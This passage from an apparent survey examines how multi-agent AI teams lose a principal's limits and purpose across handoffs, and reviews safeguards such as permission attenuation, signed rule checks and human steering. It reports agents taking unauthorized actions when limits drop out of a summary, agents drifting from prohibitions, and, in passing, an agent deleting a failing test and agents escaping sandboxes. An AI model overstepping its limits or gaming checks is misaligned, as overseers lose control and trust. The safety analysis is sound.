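### Details that never reach the next agent

Agents also lose ordinary details even when nobody puts the agents under pressure. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) asked models to build AI agents for business tasks such as reviewing contracts. In the researchers' own setup, a lead agent interviewed a simulated customer and then wrote instructions for a coding agent. The coding agent saw only those instructions and the files in the workspace, and each call to it started a new conversation.

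Most lost context is hard to measure, so the researchers tracked a detail whose presence in the code they could check, the name of the field that held attached documents, "file_data". The lead agent's instructions included this name. In one build, the lead agent told the coding agent to expect optional files but didn't name the field. The coding agent guessed three other names, and the finished program never received the contract it was supposed to review.

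The coding agent did not get the field name in time in 29 of 292 builds (9.9%). This loss was possible only in the 126 builds that involved attachments, and the rate among those was 23%. In the contract-review task, the rate was 57% (24 of 42 builds). That task's specification had no section describing the program's inputs, which may be why the lead agents left the name out so often. The contract-review builds where the name was lost scored 0.18 on average, and the others scored 0.44.

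Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each kept the name in all 18 attachment builds. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost it in 4 of 18, and the weakest model lost it in 8 of 18. Three of the models did the same tasks in setups where the agent that read the specification also wrote the code, and all of those builds could read attachments. These results make the handoff a likely cause of the loss, though a strong model can avoid it. Srivastava and colleagues consider their figure a minimum because it covers one detail and leaves out cases where the lead agent mentioned the name too late.

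### Summaries of summaries

In AppSci-Bench, the lead agent had the information and failed to pass it on. An agent may also fail to pass something on because it hasn't understood it yet. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) separates these two failures with 56 small games whose rules the players have to discover. In one game, an agent faces two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to work out that two of the lamps show how to set the dials.

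The rules of each game fit into 300 characters. In tests with the weakest of the six models, players given a correct note of that length won 95.8% of the time, and players given nothing won 0.6%. A bad result therefore means that the player lacked the rules, not the ability to follow them.

Liu compared one agent that played eight rounds and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one round each. Each agent in the chain wrote a new note of up to 300 characters for the next. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four, and between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from remembering its history was lost in the notes.

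A chain of agents that received the full record did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not cause the loss. Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. When the writers could consult the full record of earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was greatest, at least with stronger models. With one model, the share of the rules included in the notes rose from 24% to 47%.

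Asking the writers to record their evidence, revise the old note or keep a structured list made little difference. If a rule becomes visible only after several rounds, even a careful writer who has seen just one round and a short note can't state it. Agents don't have to discover a principal's explicit limits, but they may have to work out a task's purpose gradually from corrections and side remarks, and a chain of short summaries could lose that purpose in the same way.

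### What happens inside a single agent

Some of the evidence people cite about handoffs comes from agents working alone. It shows what an agent does when a limit is missing from its context or far back in it, but doesn't measure what one agent passes to another.

Agents on long tasks often replace their history with a summary to save space. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the summary leaves out limits on what the agent may do. In one task, an agent had to restore a failing online service but needed the release owner's approval before switching back to an older version. The summary included the goal and the availability of the older version but not the need for approval, and the agent switched without it.

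The researchers compared three versions of the history, with 100 runs each:

| What the agent could see | Runs with an unauthorized action |
|---|---|
| Full history | 0% |
| Summary that kept the limits | 0% |
| Summary that omitted the limits | 87% |

Shortening the history did no harm as long as the limits stayed in. The researchers removed the limits themselves, so the 87% shows what agents do once a limit is gone but doesn't measure how often summaries drop one. They also ran this comparison on four kinds of task that had already produced many violations. Across all ten kinds in that part of the study, the violation rate was 62% over 250 runs.

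In an earlier part of the study, agents that could see the limits in full still broke them in 9.3% of 300 runs when a forbidden action was available. Without the limits, the rate was 55%. Keeping a limit in view therefore greatly reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them.

Ying and colleagues suggest that summaries tend to omit limits because people and models describe progress by what is done, what remains and what comes next. A summary can cover all of that and seem complete even if it leaves out what nobody should do.

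*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports a related difference between prohibitions and positive instructions. In each trial, a model read eight formatting rules near the start of a simulated debugging session. Three required something, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. The full text stayed in the conversation, with no summary or handoff.

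Mistral Large 3's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. The model still included the incident number every time, so a supervisor who checked only for that number would have missed the decline.

The study had 4,416 trials and 12 models, but this comparison between rules covers only four models, usually with 30 trials at each point. One of the four, Gemma 4 31B, hardly ever broke a rule. In the other three, most of the decline in compliance was on one prohibition, the ban on bullet points. Mistral also broke the ban on code blocks increasingly often, but the bans on headings, first-person words and "however" mostly held. Compliance with one positive instruction was also poor, as Qwen 3.5 ended its responses with the required phrase only about a third of the time by turn 25.

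A better explanation is that models return to strong habits, such as using bullet points. Positive instructions may also last longer than prohibitions because a model's earlier compliance stays in the conversation and the model copies it, while leaving out a bullet point gives it nothing to copy. Gamage could not separate this from the effect of a longer conversation, and did not test prohibitions with real consequences, such as a ban on revealing passwords.

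These effects may add up in a team. An agent that has stopped following a ban may be less likely to include it in its handoff. If it leaves the ban out, the next agent would not know about it, like Ying and colleagues' agents whose summary lacked the limits. None of these experiments tests the whole sequence.

### When a role's objective takes over

A task can also arrive intact and still go wrong because the receiving agent gives too much weight to its own part. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) call this goal drift and say it occurs when a temporary subgoal dominates the overall goal.

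Their example for teams is a checking agent whose role is to let through only correct answers, while the team's goal is to answer the user's question. The searchers deliver a good answer, but the checker rejects it because some doubt remains. They search again, the checker rejects the next answer, and a run that had already produced a good answer can end in failure. In a fire, a checking agent might demand a second photograph of every heat spot while the crews wait for a location.

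The checker hasn't broken any instruction. "Accept only what is certain" is a reasonable rule for a checker, and whoever wrote it probably assumed the checker would apply it in moderation. Jones found nearly the opposite problem, diffusion of responsibility, and a principal who appoints a checker to fix that may end up with one that enforces its check at the team's expense.

Shen and colleagues give indirect evidence that teams stray from their goal, though they don't count how often. They added a supervisor that reads every handoff and can attach advice or send the work back. In a five-role team that answered search questions, a supervisor trained for the job raised the average score from 42.5 to 47.8 out of 100. This fits with the team having strayed from its goal, but a good adviser could also raise scores in other ways. An untrained supervisor lowered the score to 35.3, and the team needed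 24.1 turns per question instead of 9.2. Because the supervisor could reject work, it may have caused the team to stray.

### Does the loss compound?

A simple formula describes how small losses might build up along a chain. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, assume that each step keeps the principal's intent with probability 1 − e. After k steps, the share of intent lost is

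1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

If each step loses 3% (e = 0.03), five steps lose 14.1% and ten lose 26.3%. The model is conceptual, and the 3% is an assumed value. The formula shows how a loss too small to notice in one handoff can become serious after ten. But it assumes that every step loses the same share and that the losses are independent.

The formula's 26.3% assumes that failures are independent, but it is close to the worst case even if they are not. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) notes that the chance of at least one failure can never exceed the sum of the chances at each step. For ten steps with a 3% chance of failure each, that limit is 30%. If all the failures had one common cause and always happened together, the chance would be only 3%.

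The assumption of equal losses is a bigger problem. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) measured losses one step at a time. Each chain started with a brief that contained twelve facts, including deadlines and prohibitions. Six agents in turn rewrote the whole brief in a set format, and after each step a strong model tried to answer twelve questions from the latest version.

If losses were equal at every step, the later results could be predicted from the first. The table shows these predictions, calculated by applying the formula to Zeng's first-step figures. The weak model has 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

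| Model and format | Facts kept after one step | Predicted after six | Measured after six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, labelled lines | 97% | 85% | 97% |
| Weak model, carefully worded prose | 96% | 79% | 82% |
| Weak model, lines of subject, predicate and object | 82% | 30% | 61% |
| Weak model, form with fixed headings (JSON) | 80% | 26% | 75% |

The prediction is close only for the weak model writing prose. In the other cases, most or much of the loss came when the first agent converted the brief into the new format, and later agents copied what was left fairly well. The strong model kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format. When told to convey every fact and keep names and numbers word for word, it still had all the facts after six steps.

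A chain that copies messages faithfully also preserves errors, so it passes on an incorrect limit as reliably as a correct one. Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one halfway along some of the weak model's chains, and the wrong name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of them, depending on the format.

Zeng's agents had to pass on everything, which helps explain why they lost much less than Sun and colleagues' agents did. Losses can be far larger when agents must also transform the content. In one study Zeng cites, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. Zeng's experiment also measured something different from Sun and colleagues' experiment. Zeng's reader only had to find a prohibition in the text, so a brief that mentioned it merely as a caveat could still have scored well.

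No single value of e fits these results. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, e was zero when the handoff contained the original constraint and 76.7% when the writer left the approval to the next agent. At 3% per step, it would take 48 handoffs to lose as much as that single handoff did.

Liu's games don't fit the assumption of independence either. The chains lost nothing in games that a model could learn within two rounds, and lost the most in games at the edge of its ability. A rule that was hard to see was hard for every writer in the chain, so the same kind of knowledge kept going missing. The formula also doesn't allow for recovering lost information, whereas Liu's players could rediscover a rule that an earlier note had left out. An agent can't rediscover a principal's limit in this way unless it can still consult the original instructions.

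Even an accurate average can mislead a principal who has set several limits. If each limit has an independent 3% chance of being lost at each of ten steps, a brief with twelve limits keeps about nine on average, but the chance that all twelve survive is under 3%. At the lowest retention rate for Zeng's strong model, 97.3% after six steps, all twelve would survive 72% of the time. If the losses were concentrated in a few bad briefs, more of the other briefs would keep all their limits. A principal who can't accept a single breach therefore needs to know how many handoffs kept every limit, which can't be calculated from the average share of facts kept.

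## What can keep a person's instructions binding as tasks change hands?

Sun and colleagues could repair damaged handoffs because they still had the original constraint, which an agent further down a chain usually lacks. One way around this is to keep the principal's instructions where agents can't reword them, such as in the rules of the auction, a signed record, or the permissions an agent needs before it can act. Another is to rely on the principal, a teammate or an automatic check of the finished work to detect problems.

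### Rules that no score can outweigh

An agent that scores a forbidden task at zero will never claim it, but some rules depend on what other agents are doing. Suppose the fire commander lets a drone drop retardant only while a second drone watches the drop zone for people. The first drone can't tell from its own scores whether another drone is watching.

*Decentralized task allocation for heterogeneous teams with cooperation constraints* (Choi, Whitten and How, 2010) extends the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA) to tasks where cooperation between agents is preferred or required. If cooperation is only preferred, the method splits the task into parts and adjusts the scores. If it is required, the agents run a procedure that eliminates tasks whose requirements the team can't meet. A high score can therefore make up for an unmet preference but not for an unmet requirement. CBBA still converges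 with both additions.

*Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions* (Whitten, Choi and colleagues, 2011) covers more kinds of rule. One task may require another, two tasks may require each other, or two tasks may be mutually exclusive. Rules can also govern timing, such as the maximum gap between two arrivals. An agent checks whether it may bid on a task before scoring it.

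If the drop needs a watcher but watching is useful by itself, a drone may bid on the drop only when its table lists a holder for the watching task. If the two tasks need each other, this rule would leave both undone because neither could be claimed first. A drone may then claim one before the other has a holder. After a set number of rounds without a partner, it releases the task, along with every task it added to its bundle later, and uses up one of a fixed number of attempts. Once it has no attempts left, it may bid only if the partner task already has a holder.

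The dropped task stays on the list, and any drone still allowed to bid can take it. But if every drone able to do either half of a pair has run out of attempts, none of them can be the first to take a half again. The pair will then stay undone, even if drones become free later, unless someone resets the attempt counters.

Whitten and colleagues don't treat this as a failure, because their method doesn't require the team to assign every task. A drone that gives up on a task infers that its teammates either can't do the partner task or have more valuable work. The commander who ordered the drop isn't told that it was abandoned unless an engineer adds a report of unassigned tasks. The rule protects the limit by giving up the task, which may be right for a drop of retardant but could be disastrous for the search of the houses.

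The method can also change priorities. When one task depends on another and their start times clash, the agent with the dependent task gives it up, on the assumption that the other task has higher priority. Suppose searching the houses requires a drone to hover nearby as a radio relay. The relay matters only because of the search, but if the relay drone picks an unsuitable time, the searching drone gives up the search. It can bid for the search again only if it finds a start time that fits.

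In simulations, Whitten and colleagues gave 16 aircraft up to 75 tasks, some of which depended on others. For example, an aircraft striking a target needed another to supply measurements, and the two had to arrive within 20 seconds of each other. Ordinary CBBA assigned about as many tasks as the extended version, but as the number of tasks grew, more of its assigned tasks lacked a partner and could not go ahead. With the extension, every assigned task met its constraints. The extension required more computing and more messages. Its message traffic grew roughly in line with the number of tasks, while ordinary CBBA's stayed about the same. Much of the extra effort went into finding out that a task would have no partner.

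This only works if the agents' tables are right. If the watcher leaves and its message gets lost, the other drone's table still lists a watcher. That drone should therefore look for the watcher before it releases the retardant.

### A person who steers during the mission

A principal who stays in contact can correct the team when the scores or rules turn out to be wrong. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2012) tested how much this helps. Each participant supervised four simulated vehicles that divided tasks using CBBA. Participants could add search tasks and had to approve new plans, but could not command individual vehicles.

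Their software also keeps tasks from being dropped silently. An operator who wants a task done drags it into the middle of the screen, and the planner tries to fit it in. If time, fuel or more important tasks prevent that, the task pops back out, so the operator knows the team won't do it and can change something else.

Cummings and colleagues compared their participants with one person who accepted every plan the software proposed. The participants found up to 50% more targets and searched up to 30% more of the area. They did no better at tracking targets or destroying hostile ones, tasks that mostly involved calculation or following fixed rules. They were busy 44% of the time. Earlier research had found that performance can drop sharply when people are busy more than 70% of the time.

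These figures come from only 9 of the 31 participants. The researchers excluded the other 22, who ignored the prompts to review new plans or followed them only sometimes, because they performed significantly worse. The 50% therefore reflects what cooperative operators can add rather than what typical operators would.

An operator can also change what the team is trying to achieve. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012), Clare, Cummings and colleagues gave 30 people a similar set of four vehicles and one of three interfaces. One interface kept the scoring fixed. The other two let operators choose among five aims: covering the area, doing search tasks they had created, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. One of these two allowed only a single aim at a time, and the other allowed any combination.

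A selected aim had a weight of 1 and the others 0.05, so an aim that the operator had switched off could still change a close decision. The exception was destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of zero unless the operator selected it. Each person completed two 20-minute missions, and in one of them the instructions changed every five minutes.

Being able to change the aims made no significant difference to overall mission performance. But under a simple instruction to find new targets, operators who could select only one aim found more in the first five minutes than either of the other groups. They also had to change aims more often, averaging 28.3 changes per mission compared with 12.4 for those who could combine aims. Neither group was measurably busier than the operators with fixed scoring, and at some points they answered messages faster.

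During the first ten minutes of the mission with changing instructions, three operators destroyed a hostile target although the instructions forbade it. The software would not plan an attack unless the operator had selected that aim, and every launch needed the operator's approval, so both safeguards depended on the same person remembering the ban.

All three were among the ten people who could select only one aim. Clare and colleagues suggest that the constant switching made errors more likely. That is plausible, but even if the interface had made no difference, there was about a 9% chance that all three would come from the same group. Either way, a prohibition is safer if the person setting priorities can't lift it by accident.

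Human steering protects priorities and can also protect the purpose, because a person may notice a danger that nobody listed. The person needs contact with the team, enough time, and an understanding of what each change will do. One participant wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." In both experiments, one person supervised four vehicles for 20 minutes or less, so they provide little evidence about supervising hundreds of agents for days.

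### A duty to tell the others

Agents can also watch over the goal for each other. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, asked what distinguishes a team from a group of individuals who happen to want the same thing. Their answer was a joint persistent goal. Agents have such a goal to bring about p, for a reason q, when three conditions hold:

- They mutually believe that p is not yet true.
- They mutually believe that they all want p to become true.
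- Each of them keeps p as a weak goal until they mutually believe that p is true, that p is impossible, or that q no longer holds.

Mutual belief has the same endless levels as common knowledge, but the belief may be wrong. An agent with a weak goal either keeps pursuing the goal p or has privately concluded that p is done, impossible or pointless. In the latter case, it may stop working on p, but it must tell the others and try to make its conclusion a mutual belief.

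Suppose drone 3 finds that smoke has made sector 5 impossible to search. If it drops the task without telling its teammates, they may bid for the sector using their old maps and fly there one after another. A joint persistent goal requires drone 3 to tell them. The agreement also includes the purpose of the task, as the reason q. If the drones are searching sector 5 because people are camping there, a drone that sees the campers leave must report that too.

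Lost messages undermine this duty because, as with Halpern and Moses' generals, no number of acknowledgements can confirm that everyone knows. At some point Drone 3 has to assume that they do, and it may be wrong. If each drone independently misses a quarter of messages, a single broadcast reaches all five teammates only 24% of the time.

A drone that crashes can't report anything, so the team still needs a time limit on silent teammates' claims to tasks, even though this risks duplicated work. The principal also needs to count as a teammate to whom the drones must report. Otherwise the drones can fulfil their duty to each other, agree that the search is impossible, and leave the commander waiting for a result.

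### A signed record, checked before each action

An agent with a duty to report can still act on a weakened instruction that it takes to be correct. Li and colleagues therefore propose that the system store the rules instead of relying on the agents to remember them. Each rule becomes a record with an identifier, a test that software can run, the situations it applies to, its priority, an expiry time and a version number. It also includes a hash of the original wording, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. A governance layer, which is software separate from the agents, signs the record.

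This layer also keeps track of who may do what, how much of any budget remains, which information is sensitive and which permissions someone has withdrawn. It distributes a signed hash of this whole state. Before an agent takes a critical action, such as deleting a file or sending data outside the organisation, it submits the action with the latest hash it has, its permission and its evidence. The layer then checks that:

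- the hash is current, so the agent isn't relying on old rules;
- the permission is valid and covers the action's effects;
- no sensitive information goes where it shouldn't;
- the action passes the test for every active rule;
- the evidence is sufficient.

If any check fails, the layer blocks the action, and it logs the decision either way. If a handoff turns the helicopter ban into a warning, the next drone may believe it can enter the corridor, but the layer will still reject its request until the helicopter has left, because it applies the test in the original record.

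Li and colleagues state the result as an invariant, a property that holds throughout the run. Any critical action that takes place has passed all the checks under the rules in force at the time, and the log records the decision. Nobody can later change that record without detection.

The proof is short because an action runs only if it has passed every check. It relies on the standard cryptographic assumptions that nobody can forge a signature or find a different text with the same hash. The other assumptions are harder to satisfy. Every critical action must go through the checks, so someone has to decide in advance which actions are critical and make sure none can bypass the checks. For example, a check in the planning software is no use if the autopilot can enter the corridor without it.

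Every rule must also have a sound test, meaning that any action that passes the test obeys the rule. "Do not delete anything outside this folder" can have such a test, but "Be careful with this data" can't unless someone decides what counts as careful. The test also relies on a prediction of the action's effects, which may be wrong. Li and colleagues say that if the effects are uncertain, the system should repair the action, try it in isolation or ask a person.

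They accept that many instructions will never become tests. They ask for a test only where a rule decides whether a critical action may go ahead, and leave the rest to written policy and human judgment. This division is reasonable, but it means the invariant covers the limits that are easiest to state, and not the order of tasks or the purpose behind them.

To see what such checks would catch, Li and colleagues replayed 4,979 records of agent teams working with confidential information. They used a simplified version of their design that checks for disclosures and keeps a log. The table shows how often forbidden information appeared:

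| What the software checks | Final answers | Messages between agents | Shared memory | Anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.9% |
| Final answers only | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| Every transfer | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

Checking only the final answers made the teams look safe but left almost all of the exposure in place. This was a replay, so it can't show what the agents would have done after the software removed information they needed. It also didn't test whether rules remain binding when agents delegate tasks.

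Strict checking can also make the agents useless. In a further test, the strictest policy prevented every forbidden disclosure but also removed all the information that the final answers were allowed to contain. The best policy kept all of the allowed information but exposed forbidden information in 1.7% of cases. This was within the researchers' 2% limit, but a principal who tells agents never to disclose something has not agreed to that limit.

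Checking against a current record also makes the team partly dependent again on a central point, which decentralized allocation was meant to avoid. A drone that has lost contact can't confirm that its hash is current, so it must either hold off on critical actions or risk breaking a new rule. Even with good contact, the design could slow a large team down, because the hash covers the log and so changes with every decision. If the check requires an exact match, two drones that submit requests at the same moment can't both succeed, and one has to fetch the new hash and try again.

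### Permissions that can only shrink

Many researchers working on the security of AI agents propose a simpler rule for delegation: an agent can pass on only permissions that it has itself. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) writes this as

Cap(child) ⊆ Cap(parent)

where Cap is the set of things an agent may do. Applying the rule at each step shows that the last agent in a chain can never have a permission that the first one lacked, however long the chain is. If the commander's lead drone has no permission to enter sector 7, no summary or misunderstanding further down can create one.

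*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies the rule to purposes, types of data, operations, destinations and the number of further delegations allowed. In its example, a coordinating agent may summarize confidential contracts and send the results to the user or elsewhere inside the organisation. It can give a formatting agent permission to transform the text and send it to the user. If the coordinating agent tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the system rejects the delegation before the formatting agent starts work.

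The agents shouldn't calculate these permissions themselves. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), separate infrastructure gives each agent only the permissions that the previous agent held and that its own role allows. It also sets limits for the whole chain, for example on cost and the number of irreversible effects. These limits can fall from one agent to the next but never rise.

A person can also withdraw a permission without messaging every subcontractor. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a check that starts with the agent about to act and follows the chain back to the original permission. It looks for withdrawals at every step and never reuses the result of an earlier check. If the commander withdraws the first permission, every permission derived from it fails at the next check. In Smith's protocol, by contrast, a cancellation had to travel down through each contractor. The software that runs the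 check still has to receive notice of the withdrawal, so a drone that checks its own permissions while out of contact could keep acting on a withdrawn one.

If the executor in Sun and colleagues' vendor example already had permission to send the summary, reducing permissions would not have prevented the failures, because what was missing was the approval required before using that permission. An engineer could fix this by having the security reviewer issue the permission to send. The executor then could not send the summary until the review was complete, regardless of how the handoff was worded.

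*Bounded Agents* also limits combinations of actions, because several permitted actions can be harmful together. An agent that may read a confidential file and another that may write to an outside partner could leak the file between them. Neither would exceed its permissions, so checking each agent separately can't catch the leak. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) adds that an agent may have received more authority than it should be able to use at the moment. For instance, if someone takes control of a drone, the system may need to restrict the drones that received tasks from it, even though their permissions are still formally valid.

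The main drawback is that agents may end up with too little authority. A principal who leaves the choice of method open often can't know which permissions the work will require. If an agent early in the chain leaves out a necessary permission, no later agent can restore it, so work on the task stops while someone goes back up the chain to get it.

Permissions also reveal little about why an agent is acting. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how an action can have valid credentials but no longer be connected to what the user authorized, because each agent passed on only part of the task. It also warns that the case for shrinking permissions rests on a few early proposals that share a design intuition, not on a settled consensus.

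*SentinelAgent* (2026) attaches the intent to the permission, both in words and as a list of numbers representing their meaning, so the next agent has access to the purpose. But a sentence and its negation can have similar numbers, so comparing the numbers is not a sound test, in Li and colleagues' sense, of whether two instructions are similar.

### Delegating only what someone can check

Tomašev and colleagues combine several of these safeguards in a framework for large markets of agents. Along with shrinking permissions, they propose that the system automatically withdraw permissions along the whole chain if an agent starts behaving suspiciously. For high-stakes work, an agent would receive access only when needed and only for the current task, sometimes with a person's approval.

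Their most demanding proposal is that an agent should delegate a task only if someone can check the result precisely. If nobody can, the agent splits the task until each part can be checked with an available method, such as a software test or a formal proof. This would prevent some of the losses in AppSci-Bench, where a simple test with an attached document would have shown that the finished program never received the document. But parts can pass their checks and still fail when combined. Jones's teams had this problem because no agent was checking the whole system.

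When agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A often can't inspect C's work. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B check C's work and sign a statement about it. A then checks B's own work and the signed statement. A signature proves who made the statement but not that it is true, so A still depends on B being a competent checker. The researchers suggest that a trusted third party certify B's methods.

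Responsibility can also become hard to trace in a long chain, so the framework includes "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the person for new authority. Stopping to ask keeps the person's limits binding. Accepting liability compensates the person after a failure, but an agent may decide that breaking a limit is worth paying for, as with a finite penalty in an auction.

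But people can only answer so many questions. Tomašev and colleagues note that overseers who receive too many requests may start approving them without much thought. They want the system to let routine work through and require more attention when a case is uncertain or important. In Cummings and colleagues' experiment, 22 participants didn't follow the review prompts, which suggests that this is a real problem even with only four vehicles.

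Checks and negotiations also take time and money. For small, low-risk tasks, they can take more than the task is worth, so the framework would let agents skip them. Agents competing on price have a reason to skip them on other tasks too, and users with little money might have to accept unchecked work. Tomašev and colleagues therefore call for a minimum level of reliability for everyone and compulsory checks in areas such as finance and health. They propose the framework as a design and report no tests of it.

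### When a computer can check the goal itself

Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem shows what agents can do when the person assigning a goal can state it exactly. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In September 2026, a researcher and dozens of agents finished translating a proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The translation took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of code.

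*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents then reproduced the result in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. The agents received 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, along with the definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the argument and 47 results from the earlier project. One agent led the team and divided the work among 999 helpers, who claimed tasks and shared notes in a database. A grader checked each proof they submitted. The new proof was a seventh as long as the first and used a third as many output tokens.

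With this many agents, some handoffs were probably incomplete or wrong. But a misunderstanding could only waste effort, because a faulty proof would not pass the grader. The principal didn't need to follow the agents' reasoning, trust their reports or know who had done which part. The agents still had to coordinate to finish the work. In the first project, early attempts failed because agents lost track of what the others had finished.

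The check still depends on the 60 statements and their definitions meaning what the mathematicians intended. Otherwise, the agents could prove something else. Lean also lets users assume a statement without proving it, so a grader has to reject proofs that do this. People can examine 60 statements far more easily than a proof of nearly two million lines, so the principal can focus on the part where a mistake would change the goal.

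Checking the goal did not enforce limits on how the agents worked, because a proof can be correct even if an agent broke out of its isolated computer to find it. Anthropic therefore kept the agents off the internet, had a classifier check every command and file edit before it took effect, and had a separate monitor review the team's actions. A correct proof that runs to two million lines of code may also be of little help to a mathematician who wants to understand why the theorem is true.

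Some other goals can be checked almost as well. A principal can test whether a program gives the right answers, although the tests may miss something and an agent may delete one that fails. The fire commander can compare camera records with the list of twelve sectors. But nobody can check whether the search will get ground crews to a new fire in time until it has done so or failed, so the agents can't have a bad attempt rejected and try again.

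Splitting the mission into parts that someone can check helps less than it does in mathematics. The Fermat team also worked through intermediate statements, but the grader checked the theorem itself, so a badly chosen intermediate step could not produce a false result. The fire commander can check the parts but has no such final test of the whole mission. All twelve searches can be complete and correctly recorded while the fire moves towards a road that wasn't on the list. Someone who knows what the search is for has to notice the road and have the authority to change the tasks.
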